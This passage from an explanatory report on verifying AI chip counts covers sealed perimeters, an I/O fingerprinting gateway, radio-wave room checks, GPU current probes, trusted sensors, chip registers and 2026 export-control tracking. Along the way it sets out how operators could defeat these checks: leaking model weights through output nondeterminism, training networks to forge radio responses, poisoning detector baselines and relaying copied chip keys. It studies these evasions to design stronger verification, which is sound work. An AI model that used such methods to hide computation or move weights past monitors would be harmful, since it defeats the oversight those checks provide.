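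Attestation is particularly useful for chips leaving the perimeter. The formula for the limit subtracts exits, so the verifier must be sure that *at least* as many chips leave as the records show, which is the kind of claim attestation supports well. Before a crate of eight GPUs leaves, the verifier can power them up in a room that it controls. Eight different keys show that at least eight chips are leaving, provided the room has no connection through which somebody could relay a report. The verifier still has to count by eye any faulty GPUs that can't produce a report. Attestation doesn't help in the same way with arrivals, because the verifier then needs to know that *at most* eight chips are in the crate.

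Between visits, attestation can also confirm how the declared chips are configured, which visual inspection can't show. Daily reports would show any firmware change in the components that the maker chose to measure. If the firmware enforces a speed limit or keeps debugging off, inspectors won't have to check those settings by hand at each visit.

### When the claim covers a cluster

Limiting the number of chips inside the perimeter doesn't limit the size of the cluster. The 10,000 chips in the halls could work together with 400 in a building across the road through a single optical fiber, and the claim about the halls would still be true. Certifying that a cluster has no more than *N* accelerators also requires that no unmonitored link connect the hardware inside the perimeter to hardware outside it.

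A data center that serves customers can't cut every link, so researchers have looked for ways to monitor them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, design a gateway for all traffic between a data center and the outside world:

1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet header in which a sender could hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
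2. It hashes the contents and sends the verifier only the hashes. The operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier selects some of the hashes. The operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared work and checks that it gives the same output.

Some of the overwritten header fields need random values, and whoever chooses them could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two numbers. Passive optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends, so neither has to trust the other's processors.

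The gateway is meant to stop an operator from getting the results of undeclared work out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues note that it doesn't directly prevent the work. Their design assumes that the facility is physically monitored and that data can enter or leave only through the gateway. They treat undeclared computing hardware as entirely out of scope. They also leave the physical monitoring that would prevent secret communication devices to others, and they don't limit hidden messages in incoming traffic.

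Some information can leak even through the gateway. AI models don't always give the same output when rerun, so the checks must tolerate small differences, and an operator could use these differences to encode about 0.1 bits of information per token. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, Cankaya and colleagues calculate a worst-case leak of about 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per GPU, the 10,000-GPU site would leak 2 megabits per second and could send out an 810 GB model in a little over five weeks, well within the three months of the claim. Software that makes outputs exactly repeatable could reduce this leak to almost nothing. The full design still needs testing.

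The gateway provides no evidence about how many accelerators the building contains, since the hashes are the same whether or not the GPUs in the locked hall are running, as long as those GPUs connect only to one another. It does help with a claim about a cluster, since an operator that used a monitored link to share work with another site would later have to account for the traffic. But the gateway depends on the perimeter to ensure that every cable has been found and that nobody adds another.

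### Keeping the boundary closed in a working data center

Data centers are busy places, and each repair, delivery or shift change tests the boundary.

Repairs are frequent. Using Meta's figures from training Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. For 10,000 GPUs over 92 days, that comes to about 440 failures, or nearly five a day. Not every failure requires a new GPU. If one in ten does, 44 spares in a storeroom on the day of the survey would be enough for the whole period, and the faulty chips could stay inside until the end, so no accelerator would have to cross the boundary. The spares count toward the cap, so the operator could run 44 fewer chips.

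Other deliveries still arrive, and a new server or cooling unit could contain an accelerator that isn't on the packing list. Inspectors can avoid downtime by opening a server before it goes into service. MIRI also mentions X-rays, which electronics buyers already use to detect counterfeits by comparing parts with a known good example.

The loading dock needs the strictest checks because so much hardware can come through at once. At the staff entrance, even weak checks can catch a large violation, because it would take many trips. If a bag search finds a hidden GPU only 1% of the time, the chance of missing one on all of 400 separate occasions is 0.99<sup>400</sup>, or about 2%. This assumes the searches are independent, and a guard who has agreed to look away would make them all fail. MIRI therefore suggests teams from several organizations whose members watch each other. The operator will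 also worry about the verifier's staff. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear arms control, where for decades representatives of the host have accompanied inspectors at all times.

If a fire alarm releases every door and sends the guards outside, the continuity premise fails even though nobody is at fault. The parties should agree beforehand which areas the inspectors will survey again after an emergency, and how soon. Otherwise, each alarm could lead to a dispute about cheating.

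How much cables and stray signals matter depends on the claim. No cable or radio wave can carry a GPU into a room, so for a claim about the halls, an opening matters only if a bare processor would fit through it. A claim about a cluster is far more demanding, because hardware inside could exchange data with hardware outside by other routes than the monitored fibers. MIRI considers radio, sound, power lines, cooling pipes and hidden fiber, and recommends several defenses for use together:

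- sheet-metal enclosures around groups of racks, with bends in the openings for air and cables
- filters on power lines
- electrical grounding of pipes and coolant, and a break in the water column to stop sound
- jamming, and sensors that listen for signals that shouldn't be there
- unannounced inspections for hidden equipment

The survey aims to limit traffic across the perimeter to a few kilobits per second, which requires much cheaper defenses than blocking every bit. At five kilobits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. This limit also makes it very hard for outside chips to contribute usefully to a training run, though MIRI warns that training can work with far less bandwidth than it normally uses, with a moderate loss of performance.

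Parts would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks, about 0.1–0.5% of the racks' price. Guards and inspections cost extra, and taking apart ten racks to look for hidden devices could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. These figures come from three weeks of research. MIRI recommends building a prototype and letting experts attack it before anyone relies on the design.

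Smaller enclosures also make it easier to recover from a broken seal. If each enclosure holds eight of NVIDIA's current 72-GPU racks, or 576 GPUs, a site with 10,000 GPUs needs 18 enclosures. If one seal breaks, the inspectors have to recount 576 GPUs instead of 10,000. The outer boundary is still necessary, because the boxed GPU in the loading area isn't inside any of the enclosures.

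## What trusted sensors must guarantee

Guards and inspectors can't watch every door, hall and storeroom for three months, so a verifier will probably also want cameras and other sensors. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the fences and cameras that data centers already have are likely good enough for the perimeter if both sides can monitor them. Inside the halls, inspectors would more likely install their own cameras and point them at the chips to see whether anyone adds, removes or modifies any.

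Unlike attestation, a camera doesn't need the chip's cooperation, so it can record a switched-off GPU. But it has to spend months in the operator's building, and a camera that faces the wrong corridor or sends last week's pictures is no evidence about today. For sensors to support the claim "no more than *N* accelerators", they need to meet five requirements:

1. Coverage: a chip would affect the readings wherever it could be within the claim's scope, including the loading area and the space above the ceiling.
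2. Sensitivity: the smallest addition that would make the claim false changes the readings by more than they normally vary. If a site has already reached its limit, that addition is a single boxed GPU.
3. Freshness and origin: each reading comes from the right place and the right time.
4. Honest baseline: if the verifier compares readings with an earlier reference, the site complied with the claim when the verifier recorded that reference.
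5. Tolerable false alarm rate: with the alarm threshold low enough for the required sensitivity, the verifier can still afford to investigate every alarm.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also reduces sensitivity, so more violations go undetected. The total variation bound limits how far any threshold can reduce both errors. A verifier will notice if there are too many false alarms. Failures of coverage, freshness or the baseline are more dangerous because they usually produce no alarm.

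### Checking a closed room with radio waves

*Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe et al., 2023) tests a method for checking remotely that nothing in a closed room has changed. The method is intended for stored nuclear warheads, since a bunker's owner may refuse cameras and regular visits, but the paper also mentions data centers as a possible use.

Radio waves reflect off walls and objects, so the signal between two antennas depends on where everything in the room is and can serve as a kind of fingerprint for the room. If that fingerprint never changed, the operator could replay it, just as it could replay an attestation report without a nonce. In the Max Planck Society's *Trust is good, control is safer*, Tobisch compares such a replay to sticking a photo in front of a surveillance camera.

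The team's solution was to put 20 small aluminum mirrors on motors in the room. Each combination of mirror positions produces a different fingerprint, and the check works as follows:

1. The verifier visits once, installs the equipment and seals the room.
2. It chooses many random mirror settings, measures the room's response to each and keeps the list secret.
3. From then on it works remotely. It sends the operator settings from the list, mixed with other random settings, and the operator must return each response within a short time.
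4. If a setting is on the list, the verifier compares the response with the original. It then deletes that setting so that nobody can reuse the answer.

The operator can't tell which settings are on the list because they are all random.

The test room was a steel container, 6 by 2.2 by 2.1 meters, holding empty steel drums. For each setting, the team measured the signal at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz. Over four weeks, repeated responses to the same setting stayed much closer together than responses to different settings, even though temperature and humidity varied. Moving a drum by about 1 mm raised the mismatch to more than three standard deviations above its long-term average for an undisturbed room. Moving the drum 7.5 mm had about the same effect as removing it.

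An operator who wanted to open the room undetected would need another source of correct answers. Recording them all in advance would take about 15 billion years. Each of the 20 mirrors has at least eight positions that the verifier can reliably distinguish, so there are at least 8<sup>20</sup> settings, or about 10<sup>18</sup>, and each measurement takes 0.4 seconds. Simulating the room's radio waves within a few seconds would mean solving for about a trillion unknowns, roughly a thousand times more than the largest such simulations on supercomputers at the time. Building an exact physical copy would also be very hard, especially if the inspector had left irregular objects in the room, such as crumpled aluminum foil.

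A more serious threat is an operator who trains a neural network to predict the responses. Trained on a million examples, the team's best network couldn't fool the verifier if the room had 16 or more mirrors. Extrapolating from their results, Tobisch and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need about 3 million examples for 16 mirrors (two weeks of continuous measurement) and 11 million for 20 mirrors (eight weeks).

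Eight weeks is less than the three months covered by the example claim. An operator who began measuring on 1 March might have a working model by late April, and could then open the room while the model answered the verifier. Adding mirrors would lengthen the attack, although a better learning method might shorten it again. An AI company has plenty of computing power to train the network, but that doesn't help it collect examples faster, because the room can give only one response at a time.

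The method doesn't require trusted sensor hardware on site, which is a great advantage. The operator can run the antennas and electronics itself, since tampering with them doesn't help it predict the right answers. The method also passes the silent-chip test in principle, because a metal object scatters radio waves whether or not it is switched on. Tobisch and colleagues wanted to show that stored items were still there, but adding an object should also change the response. The drums they moved and removed were much larger than a boxed GPU, so a verifier would have to test whether adding a GPU in various parts of the room changes the response enough to detect.

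The verifier would also have to choose a threshold. If normal variation followed a bell curve, about one reading in 740 from an undisturbed room would lie more than three standard deviations above the average. A threshold set there would cause about two false alarms a day at one check a minute. The verifier could wait for several bad readings in a row, but a change in temperature might affect all of them. Three months of checks at this rate would also use up about 132,000 secret settings, which the verifier would need about 15 hours to measure during its visit.

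The method can show only that nothing has changed since that visit. If a crate of eight GPUs is in the room when the verifier measures the responses, the crate becomes part of the fingerprint. Later checks will pass while the crate is there, and removing it will set off an alarm. The verifier therefore has to search the room before taking the measurements, just as it has to survey the contents of a sealed perimeter.

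### Could this work in a running data center?

In a working data hall, spinning fans or technicians making repairs could disturb the radio response more than a drum moving by a millimeter would. The method suits places where nothing is supposed to move, such as a storeroom of spare GPUs, a hall the operator says is empty, or racks that an agreement requires the operator to keep switched off.

Even in a storeroom, whenever a technician takes out a spare, the verifier has to return, check the room and measure a new list of responses. If the operator instead kept its 44 spares in 11 small containers, each with its own mirrors, taking one out would invalidate the reference responses for only the container that held it, which covers four spares.

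*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) describes a related method that uses two antennas inside a metal computer case to detect someone probing the electronics. To test it, a robot lowered needles through small holes in the lid. In an empty box, the system detected needles 0.1 mm thick once they were 16 mm inside. In a working server, it detected needles 1 mm thick at a depth of 40 mm over a ten-day test.

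The server was a harder case because its fans and changing temperature also affected the signal. During the test, its processors alternated between idling and full load, and the radio response changed with them. To compensate, Staat and colleagues recorded normal operation first and ignored the 30% of frequencies that varied most. Readings with and without a needle still overlapped slightly at some moments, and the system would have missed the needle at those moments.

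The antennas also covered parts of the server poorly, so the long test used only 117 of the 170 holes through which a needle could enter. Areas close to the metal walls can be insensitive as well. More antennas could help, and an accelerator is much easier to detect than a needle, but a verifier would still need to map the blind spots before relying on such a system.

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single fan can disrupt radio-based tamper detection. With the fan running, the ordinary system had a false alarm rate of 83%. Raising the threshold fixed the false alarms but left a miss rate of 77%. The team then added a reconfigurable surface, a panel that can change how it reflects radio waves. With the panel tuned to reduce the fan's influence, the system raised no false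 alarms and missed about 23% of the tampering.

If the misses were independent, three checks would bring the miss rate down to about 1%, but all three would miss an object that stayed in a blind spot. Keeping the panel's settings secret also makes it harder for an attacker to inject a false signal, as the secret mirror positions do in the container. Kumar, Paar and Staat (2026) warn in *The Battle of Metasurfaces* that attackers can use such surfaces too.

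At eight GPUs per server, a site with 10,000 GPUs would need about 1,250 anti-tamper radio systems. Cost might not rule this out, since Staat and colleagues also got useful results, with some loss of accuracy, from radio chips that cost less than five dollars each. But each repair would require a new reference for that server, and the aisles and storerooms would need separate coverage. Like the protocols for sensor networks, anti-tamper radio assumes an honest owner, so the verifier would have to control the monitoring electronics or rely on secret settings. For a busy hall, cameras and searches at the door still look more practical.

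### Measuring the current that a GPU draws

Other sensors measure what a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current probe to the main power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and sampled the current about 200,000 times a second. The aim was to detect an operator who secretly trains a model on a GPU declared for other work.

The detector learned only from recordings of declared work (reading prompts, generating text and idling). It scored how unusual each five-second stretch looked. The threshold was the level that 5% of scores from separate recordings of declared work exceeded. Since a single high score could be a fluke, the alarm started only when three of five consecutive, overlapping stretches scored above the threshold.

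The experiment recorded 23.4 hours of current. On the test day, the GPU alternated between declared text generation and hidden training, in episodes lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The detector caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

This is an impressive result for a detector that had never seen an example of training, but the false alarm rate might still be too high for a large site. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per GPU, 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 an hour. The true rate is also uncertain, because the GPU was idle for most of the 8.8 hours. It generated text for less than half an hour. There were no false alarms in that time, but it was too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour.

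The experiment's most useful result concerns baselines. Kimpson left some declared work out of the recordings. When both the examples and the threshold recordings contained only text generation, the detector signalled an alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. Such a detector is useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong.

The detector did worse after a smaller mistake, in which Kimpson kept text generation as the only example but included idling in the threshold recordings. Because the detector had no examples of idling, it gave idling high scores, which pushed the threshold above the scores for hidden training. It then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on declared work, so to the verifier it looked as if it was working perfectly.

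An operator could cause a similar failure on purpose. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of threshold recordings, and the detector stopped catching its hardest case, in which training ran alongside declared work without pauses. It still flagged over 99% of undisguised training, so a verifier who tested it only on that would have found nothing wrong.

Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and spread them over several sessions. In a rough check, a detector using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of declared work on other days. The verifier should also test the detector with known examples of training that resemble declared work as closely as possible. The operator in this study didn't adapt its methods to the detector, and the experiment covered only one GPU and one small model, so the detector could perform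 worse against a determined operator.

Measuring how much computation took place is harder still. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, assume a perfect power meter that nobody can tamper with. The operator can still hide work, because the energy cost of an operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. It can run the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the energy it saves on something else. The hidden work *H* then satisfies

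$$H \leq \frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\,D + \Delta E}{r_{\text{hidden}}}.$$

Here *D* is the number of declared operations, and *r*<sub>high</sub> and *r*<sub>low</sub> are the most and least energy each might use. Δ*E* is the uncertainty about overheads such as cooling, and *r*<sub>hidden</sub> is the least energy a hidden operation can use. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

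Kimpson and colleagues calculate from measurements on NVIDIA A100s that the meter might fail to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the operator may run hidden work in a faster number format than the declared work. It falls to 0.059 under the strictest conditions they consider, where the verifier can, for example, rerun the declared work at a known voltage and clock speed. At a site with 10,000 GPUs, even 0.059 of full capacity would equal the output of 590 GPUs, more than the 400 in the locked hall could add.

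A current probe also measures only the GPU it is attached to, so probes on all 10,000 declared GPUs would give no evidence about the locked hall. Undeclared GPUs do affect site-wide power and heat while they run, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that about 100 H100-class chips could fit in a container with no noticeable external cooling.

### Equipment that both sides must trust

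A verifier can trust a reading only if it can trust the equipment that produces it. GPUs already report their own power use and temperature, but software under the operator's control reads those values. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out that the operator could invent them, or replay values from permitted work while the chip does something else. The verifier's own probe avoids this problem but requires physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

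The operator may not want the verifier's probe either, because a sensor beside expensive chips could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage, as Baker and colleagues note. They suggest using devices that both sides have examined, with limits on what the devices can transmit. The operator needs to confirm that a device doesn't leak secrets, which arms-control specialists call certification, and the verifier needs to confirm that its readings are true, which they call authentication.

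Arms-control researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because a detailed radiation measurement of a nuclear warhead could reveal its design. An "information barrier" is a device that takes such a measurement and displays only "pass" or "fail". *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that almost thirty years of research had not produced a version that both the host country and the inspectors would accept. Modern electronics are so complicated that nobody could convincingly rule out a hidden switch, such as one that makes the device display "pass" whenever the host wants.

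Kütt and Glaser built their own version around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has about 4,200 transistors, while modern ones have billions, so there is little room for a hidden function. Researchers have also mapped its entire circuit from photographs. It is implausible that anyone in the 1970s built a flaw into the chip to defeat an inspection device nobody had yet imagined. The prototype could detect subtle differences between radiation sources in two to three minutes.

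The idea could also work for simple data-center sensors, such as door switches. It would not work for Kimpson's current probe, because the Apple IIe is too slow. It takes about 50 microseconds to process one radiation event, which limits it to 20,000 events a second, a tenth of the rate at which Kimpson sampled the H200. The prototype also needs newer parts to connect the detector, and both sides would have to check those parts. The radio-wave check in the container largely avoids the problem, because the verifier compares the responses on its own computer.

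The verifier also has to worry about what happens to its equipment between inspections. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules under New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. If inspectors supplied the equipment, they had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could take it partly apart in their presence, and it stayed in a host-controlled building between uses.

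New START inspectors used neutron detectors mainly to confirm the absence of nuclear material on certain delivery systems. Plutonium emits neutrons whether or not its owner cooperates. A boxed GPU emits nothing comparable, so chip inspectors need a sensor that detects the object itself.

Vavrek and colleagues propose a way to detect tampering in which the inspector tests the equipment with a secret sequence of random settings before the host receives it. The inspector repeats the sequence afterward and compares the results, allowing for the natural randomness of radiation. In a demonstration, this exposed two kinds of malicious code, including one that added false radiation counts during a chosen period. Because the test covers the whole device, it can reveal changes that a check of the main program would miss. The inspector must run the second test before the host can undo the tampering.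 Vavrek and colleagues still describe authentication as an open problem.

A verifier at a data center could run a similar test by carrying a boxed GPU into the loading area without warning and seeing whether the alarm sounds. If it stays silent, the sensors lack coverage or sensitivity, or somebody has tampered with them. An alarm wouldn't prove that the sensors always work, because a hidden switch could disable them whenever inspectors are away.

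## Accounting for every chip from the factory

Sealing a site or installing sensors requires the operator to let the verifier's people and equipment into the building. Attestation can support a claim of absence without that access in one situation. A chip register must list the identity key and last confirmed location of every accelerator ever made, and attestation must prove that each of those chips is somewhere else. No chips would then be left to hide at the site.

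This method could also cover unreported data centers. A verifier can't seal or search a building it doesn't know about, but the chips inside it came from a factory, and the register would show them as missing.

### Subtracting the chips that are elsewhere

The verifier uses attestation to show that at least a certain number of chips are away from the site, then subtracts that number from the world total.

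Let *R* be the number of chips on the register and *U* the number of accelerators that exist but aren't on it. At most *R* + *U* accelerators exist. Let *A* be the number of registered chips that the evidence places elsewhere, and *F* the number of those that are really at the site. At least *A* − *F* chips are then elsewhere, so the number at the site satisfies

$$n \leq (R + U) - (A - F) = (R - A) + U + F.$$

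Suppose the register lists 1,000,000 chips. When the verifier challenges them all, 10,000 respond from the site, 975,000 respond from elsewhere and 15,000 don't respond. If none of the responses from elsewhere are false, the site holds at most 25,000 registered chips, plus any unregistered ones.

The 10,000 answers from the site show that it holds at least 10,000 chips, but the upper limit would still be 25,000 if none of those chips had answered. The verifier learns the most from chips in other owners' buildings, even though those aren't the chips it is worried about.

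The method passes the silent-chip test for registered chips. If an operator moves 400 more of them into the locked hall from another data center where they were answering, they stop answering and the limit rises by 400. If they were already among the 15,000 silent chips, the limit already includes them.

Even at a response rate of 98.5%, the silent chips outnumber the site's declared chips by 50%. To rule out a hidden group of 400, the verifier would have to locate about 99.96% of the 990,000 chips that aren't answering from the site.

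The same 15,000 chips could be at any other site, so they raise every site's limit. If the world has 50 sites like this one, each gets a limit of 25,000 registered chips, although all 50 together can't be hiding more than 15,000. The method therefore suits claims about a whole country better. If 300,000 chips respond from inside a country and the same 15,000 remain unaccounted for, the country has at most 315,000 registered chips, only 5% more than the confirmed number, plus any unregistered chips.

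### What the subtraction assumes

The verifier can ignore *U* and *F* only if five premises hold:

1. The register lists every accelerator that the participating manufacturers have made.
2. Nobody else manufactures accelerators.
3. Nobody can copy a key or move it out of its chip.
4. The location evidence reliably shows that a chip isn't at the site.
5. The chips all answer at the same time, or close enough together that none can travel to the site between answers.

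If either of the premises about manufacturing fails, *U* is above zero. If any of the other three fails, *F* can be.

### Registering every chip

The idea of such a register goes back to Yonadav Shavit, who proposed a "chip owner directory" in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Efficient training chips need to be made at the 14-nanometer scale or below, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities could do this. Shavit suggested monitoring their production lines, for example with continuous video of key machines, and watching sales of lithography equipment (the machines that print circuits onto silicon) to detect new factories.

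The silicon wafers then go to other companies for cutting and packaging. There are more of these companies, so Shavit wanted a chain of custody in which the latest holder is responsible for anything that goes missing. The chain ends when the directory links each chip's unique ID to its final owner, and owners must report any later sale or damage.

Shavit wanted the directory mainly so that inspectors could check a random sample of chips for signs of a forbidden training run. Shavit estimated that, with 10 million chips in the world, about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021, could catch a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The directory can serve this purpose even if some chips are missing from it. Shavit would exempt the small share of data-center chips that individuals buy, and accepted that governments might never find some of the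 hundreds of thousands already sold. Those chips limit how small a training run the system can detect. But for a claim about one site, every exempt or lost chip adds one to *U*.

Later proposals fill in parts of the scheme. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving each state-of-the-art chip a unique ID and requiring producers, sellers and resellers to report every transfer. For chips already in use, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a "census" based on chipmakers' records and any government registries. According to the paper, the computing power left unaccounted for should shrink until it is comparable to other marginal sources, such as consumer chips. That may be enough to enforce a limit on the largest training runs, but an amount that seems marginal worldwide could still be many times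 larger than 400 chips.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have inspectors compare the register with factory output logs, customs documents and the purchase records of large cloud companies. If a factory recorded a working chip as scrap and sold it privately, this comparison might reveal the sale. The paper also mentions putting serial numbers on a blockchain, which would make entries hard to alter later but would not add missing entries or correct ones that were false from the start.

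### Showing that a chip is somewhere else

The most developed way to locate a chip remotely is to time its answers to trusted "landmark" servers. As with distance bounding, a quick answer shows that whoever holds the key is within a certain distance of the landmark. The verifier can use this to rule out the chip being at the site without knowing its exact position. If the answer puts the chip within 100 kilometers of a landmark in Singapore, for example, it can't be at a site in Norway.

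This protects well against relayed answers, because a chip in Norway can't receive a challenge from Singapore and reply in time, but it doesn't protect against copied keys. If the operator extracted the keys of the 400 chips in the locked hall and sent them to an accomplice in Singapore, an ordinary computer there could sign all 400 answers correctly and on time. The register would list the chips in Singapore while they trained a model in the locked hall, so *F* would be 400 and the verifier's limit would be 400 too low.

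In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying GPUs by their physical differences instead of by stored keys. In small-scale tests, their method recognized GPUs it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy. Identifying chips in a register of a million would be much harder, especially if operators were trying to fool the method.

The verifier can also ask owners to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes this method and rates its effectiveness as high. If 400 of the 975,000 answers from elsewhere came from copied keys, the verifier would have to recall about 7,300 chips to have a 95% chance of selecting at least one of the 400. Shavit assumes that an inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so about 30 inspectors could check them in three months.

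But a recall catches the operator only if the deadline is too short to fetch the chip from the locked hall, or if extracting the key left visible damage. Shavit expects most physical attacks to leave such damage.

Each chip must also answer challenges often. If the verifier spreads its challenges over a month, a chip can answer from Singapore in the first week and spend the rest of the month in the locked hall. The verifier can rule this out for a whole period only if the time between a chip's answers is shorter than a round trip to the site. A chip in a data center half an hour's drive away would have to answer at least once an hour. Hourly answers from 975,000 chips come to only about 270 a second, which a network can easily carry. The schedule is harder for owners to meet, because whenever a chip misses an answer during repairs or a power cut, the verifier can no longer say that the chip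 stayed away from the site.

### Dead, stored and traveling chips

Many chips will be silent for innocent reasons, but the formula counts them all as if they might be at the site.

In the spares calculation for the sealed perimeter, one GPU needed replacing for every 500,000 hours of use. At that rate, a million GPUs running all year would lose about 17,500, more than all the silent chips in the example. Unless someone proves what happened to the failed GPUs, the limit loosens every year.

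New chips can't respond to checks until somebody installs them, and Avellar and Grunewald note that timing checks offer limited visibility during shipping and warehousing. If manufacturers make 100,000 chips a year and each takes four weeks to reach its data center, about 7,700 are in transit at any time.

Stored chips can be by far the largest group. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 NVIDIA H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. If a register included that many chips that weren't attesting, the limit for a single site would be meaningless until inspectors had counted the chips in the warehouses.

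Evidence that a chip is elsewhere doesn't have to be cryptographic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that it is easy to show stored chips aren't running, for example by stacking them on a table instead of installing them in racks. To tighten the limit for halls A to D, the verifier only needs to know that the table is in another building, whether or not the chips work. A sealed warehouse can provide that assurance while the seal holds.

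The table shows how evidence of this kind might reduce the 15,000 silent chips.

| Why the chips are silent | Chips | Evidence obtained | Still unlocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In transit | 7,700 | Inspectors watched workers load and seal containers with 7,000 of them, which are now at sea | 700 |
| In storage | 3,000 | Inspectors counted all of them in a sealed warehouse | 0 |
| Dead | 4,000 | Owners handed over 3,500 of them | 500 |
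| Unexplained | 300 | None | 300 |
| Total | 15,000 | | 1,500 |

The limit for the site falls from 25,000 to 11,500, though *U* and *F* must still be added. This is a large improvement, but it required inspectors at ports, warehouses and repair shops, and the remaining 1,500 chips are enough to fill the locked hall almost four times.

Shavit suggested investigating the rare cases in which one owner loses many chips or destroys them beyond recognition. An operator who wanted 400 chips for the locked hall might avoid an investigation by reporting a few losses each month under several company names. Requiring owners to hand over every dead chip would make this harder, but the verifier would have to check that each one is the registered chip and not a replica.

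### Where chip tracking stands in late 2026

Export controls have so far been the main reason for tracking AI chips. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, mentions an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner equates their combined computing power to that of one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026.

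The true number is very uncertain. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security have built statistical models of the total, but they have data only on detected smuggling. Feldgoise says it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of smuggling remains hidden. The estimated total would be five times as large at 90% as at 50%.

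Other records indicate that restricted chips still reach China. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research nonprofit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate filings to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

Smuggled chips mostly come from known manufacturers, so a complete production register would list them, but it wouldn't show where they are. If 450,000 chips on the example's register were silent instead of 15,000, the upper limit on chips at the site would be 460,000, or 46 times the declared number. The verifier could still use the register to count the keys that don't respond, rather than guess how much smuggling remains hidden.

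US regulators have no such register. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, has license applications and export filings. These show how many chips companies have shipped over time, but not how many are at a given place now. Some approved foreign data centers must keep inventory logs, but they report only twice a year.

Tracing chips through shipping documents is also difficult, because a few large distributors sell to many small resellers scattered worldwide and documents can be forged. Avellar and Grunewald think document checks would work mainly against cheats of low to moderate sophistication. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older method, in which employees watched a production run, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed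 crate. This is close to what the register needs, but it is expensive and open to abuse.

CSET compared five ways to locate an exported chip: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. It asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and geolocation by timing signals to trusted servers met all four criteria. CSET judged mail-in inspections not secure enough, although Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests highly. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did.

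According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET still sees serious limitations in timing, which it says is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart. If 30,000 of the 975,000 chips in the example are in other data centers within 20 miles of the site, the verifier can't exclude them by timing alone, and the limit rises from 25,000 to 55,000. Someone would have to inspect those data centers as well.

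NVIDIA's own tool covers only some of its chips. In November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require its previously optional Fleet Intelligence service for cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for BIS audits. NVIDIA says the service covers over 100,000 data-center GPUs, less than a quarter of the number in the smuggling estimate. The company also plans to keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

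Voltgrid News reports that NVIDIA gave no start date and no total for the chips it has sold, so the share the tool covers is unknown. The tool's attestation reportedly works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. That would exclude the H200s in Hong Kong, which belong to the older Hopper generation, even after someone plugs them in.

Congress may go further and mandate location checks through the Chip Security Act, which senators are considering for the annual defense bill, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. NVIDIA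 did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Under the bill's toughest option, a GPU would have to signal its location when it comes online. That could expose a smuggled chip whose new owner connects it to the internet, but not one that stays in a box or on an isolated network.

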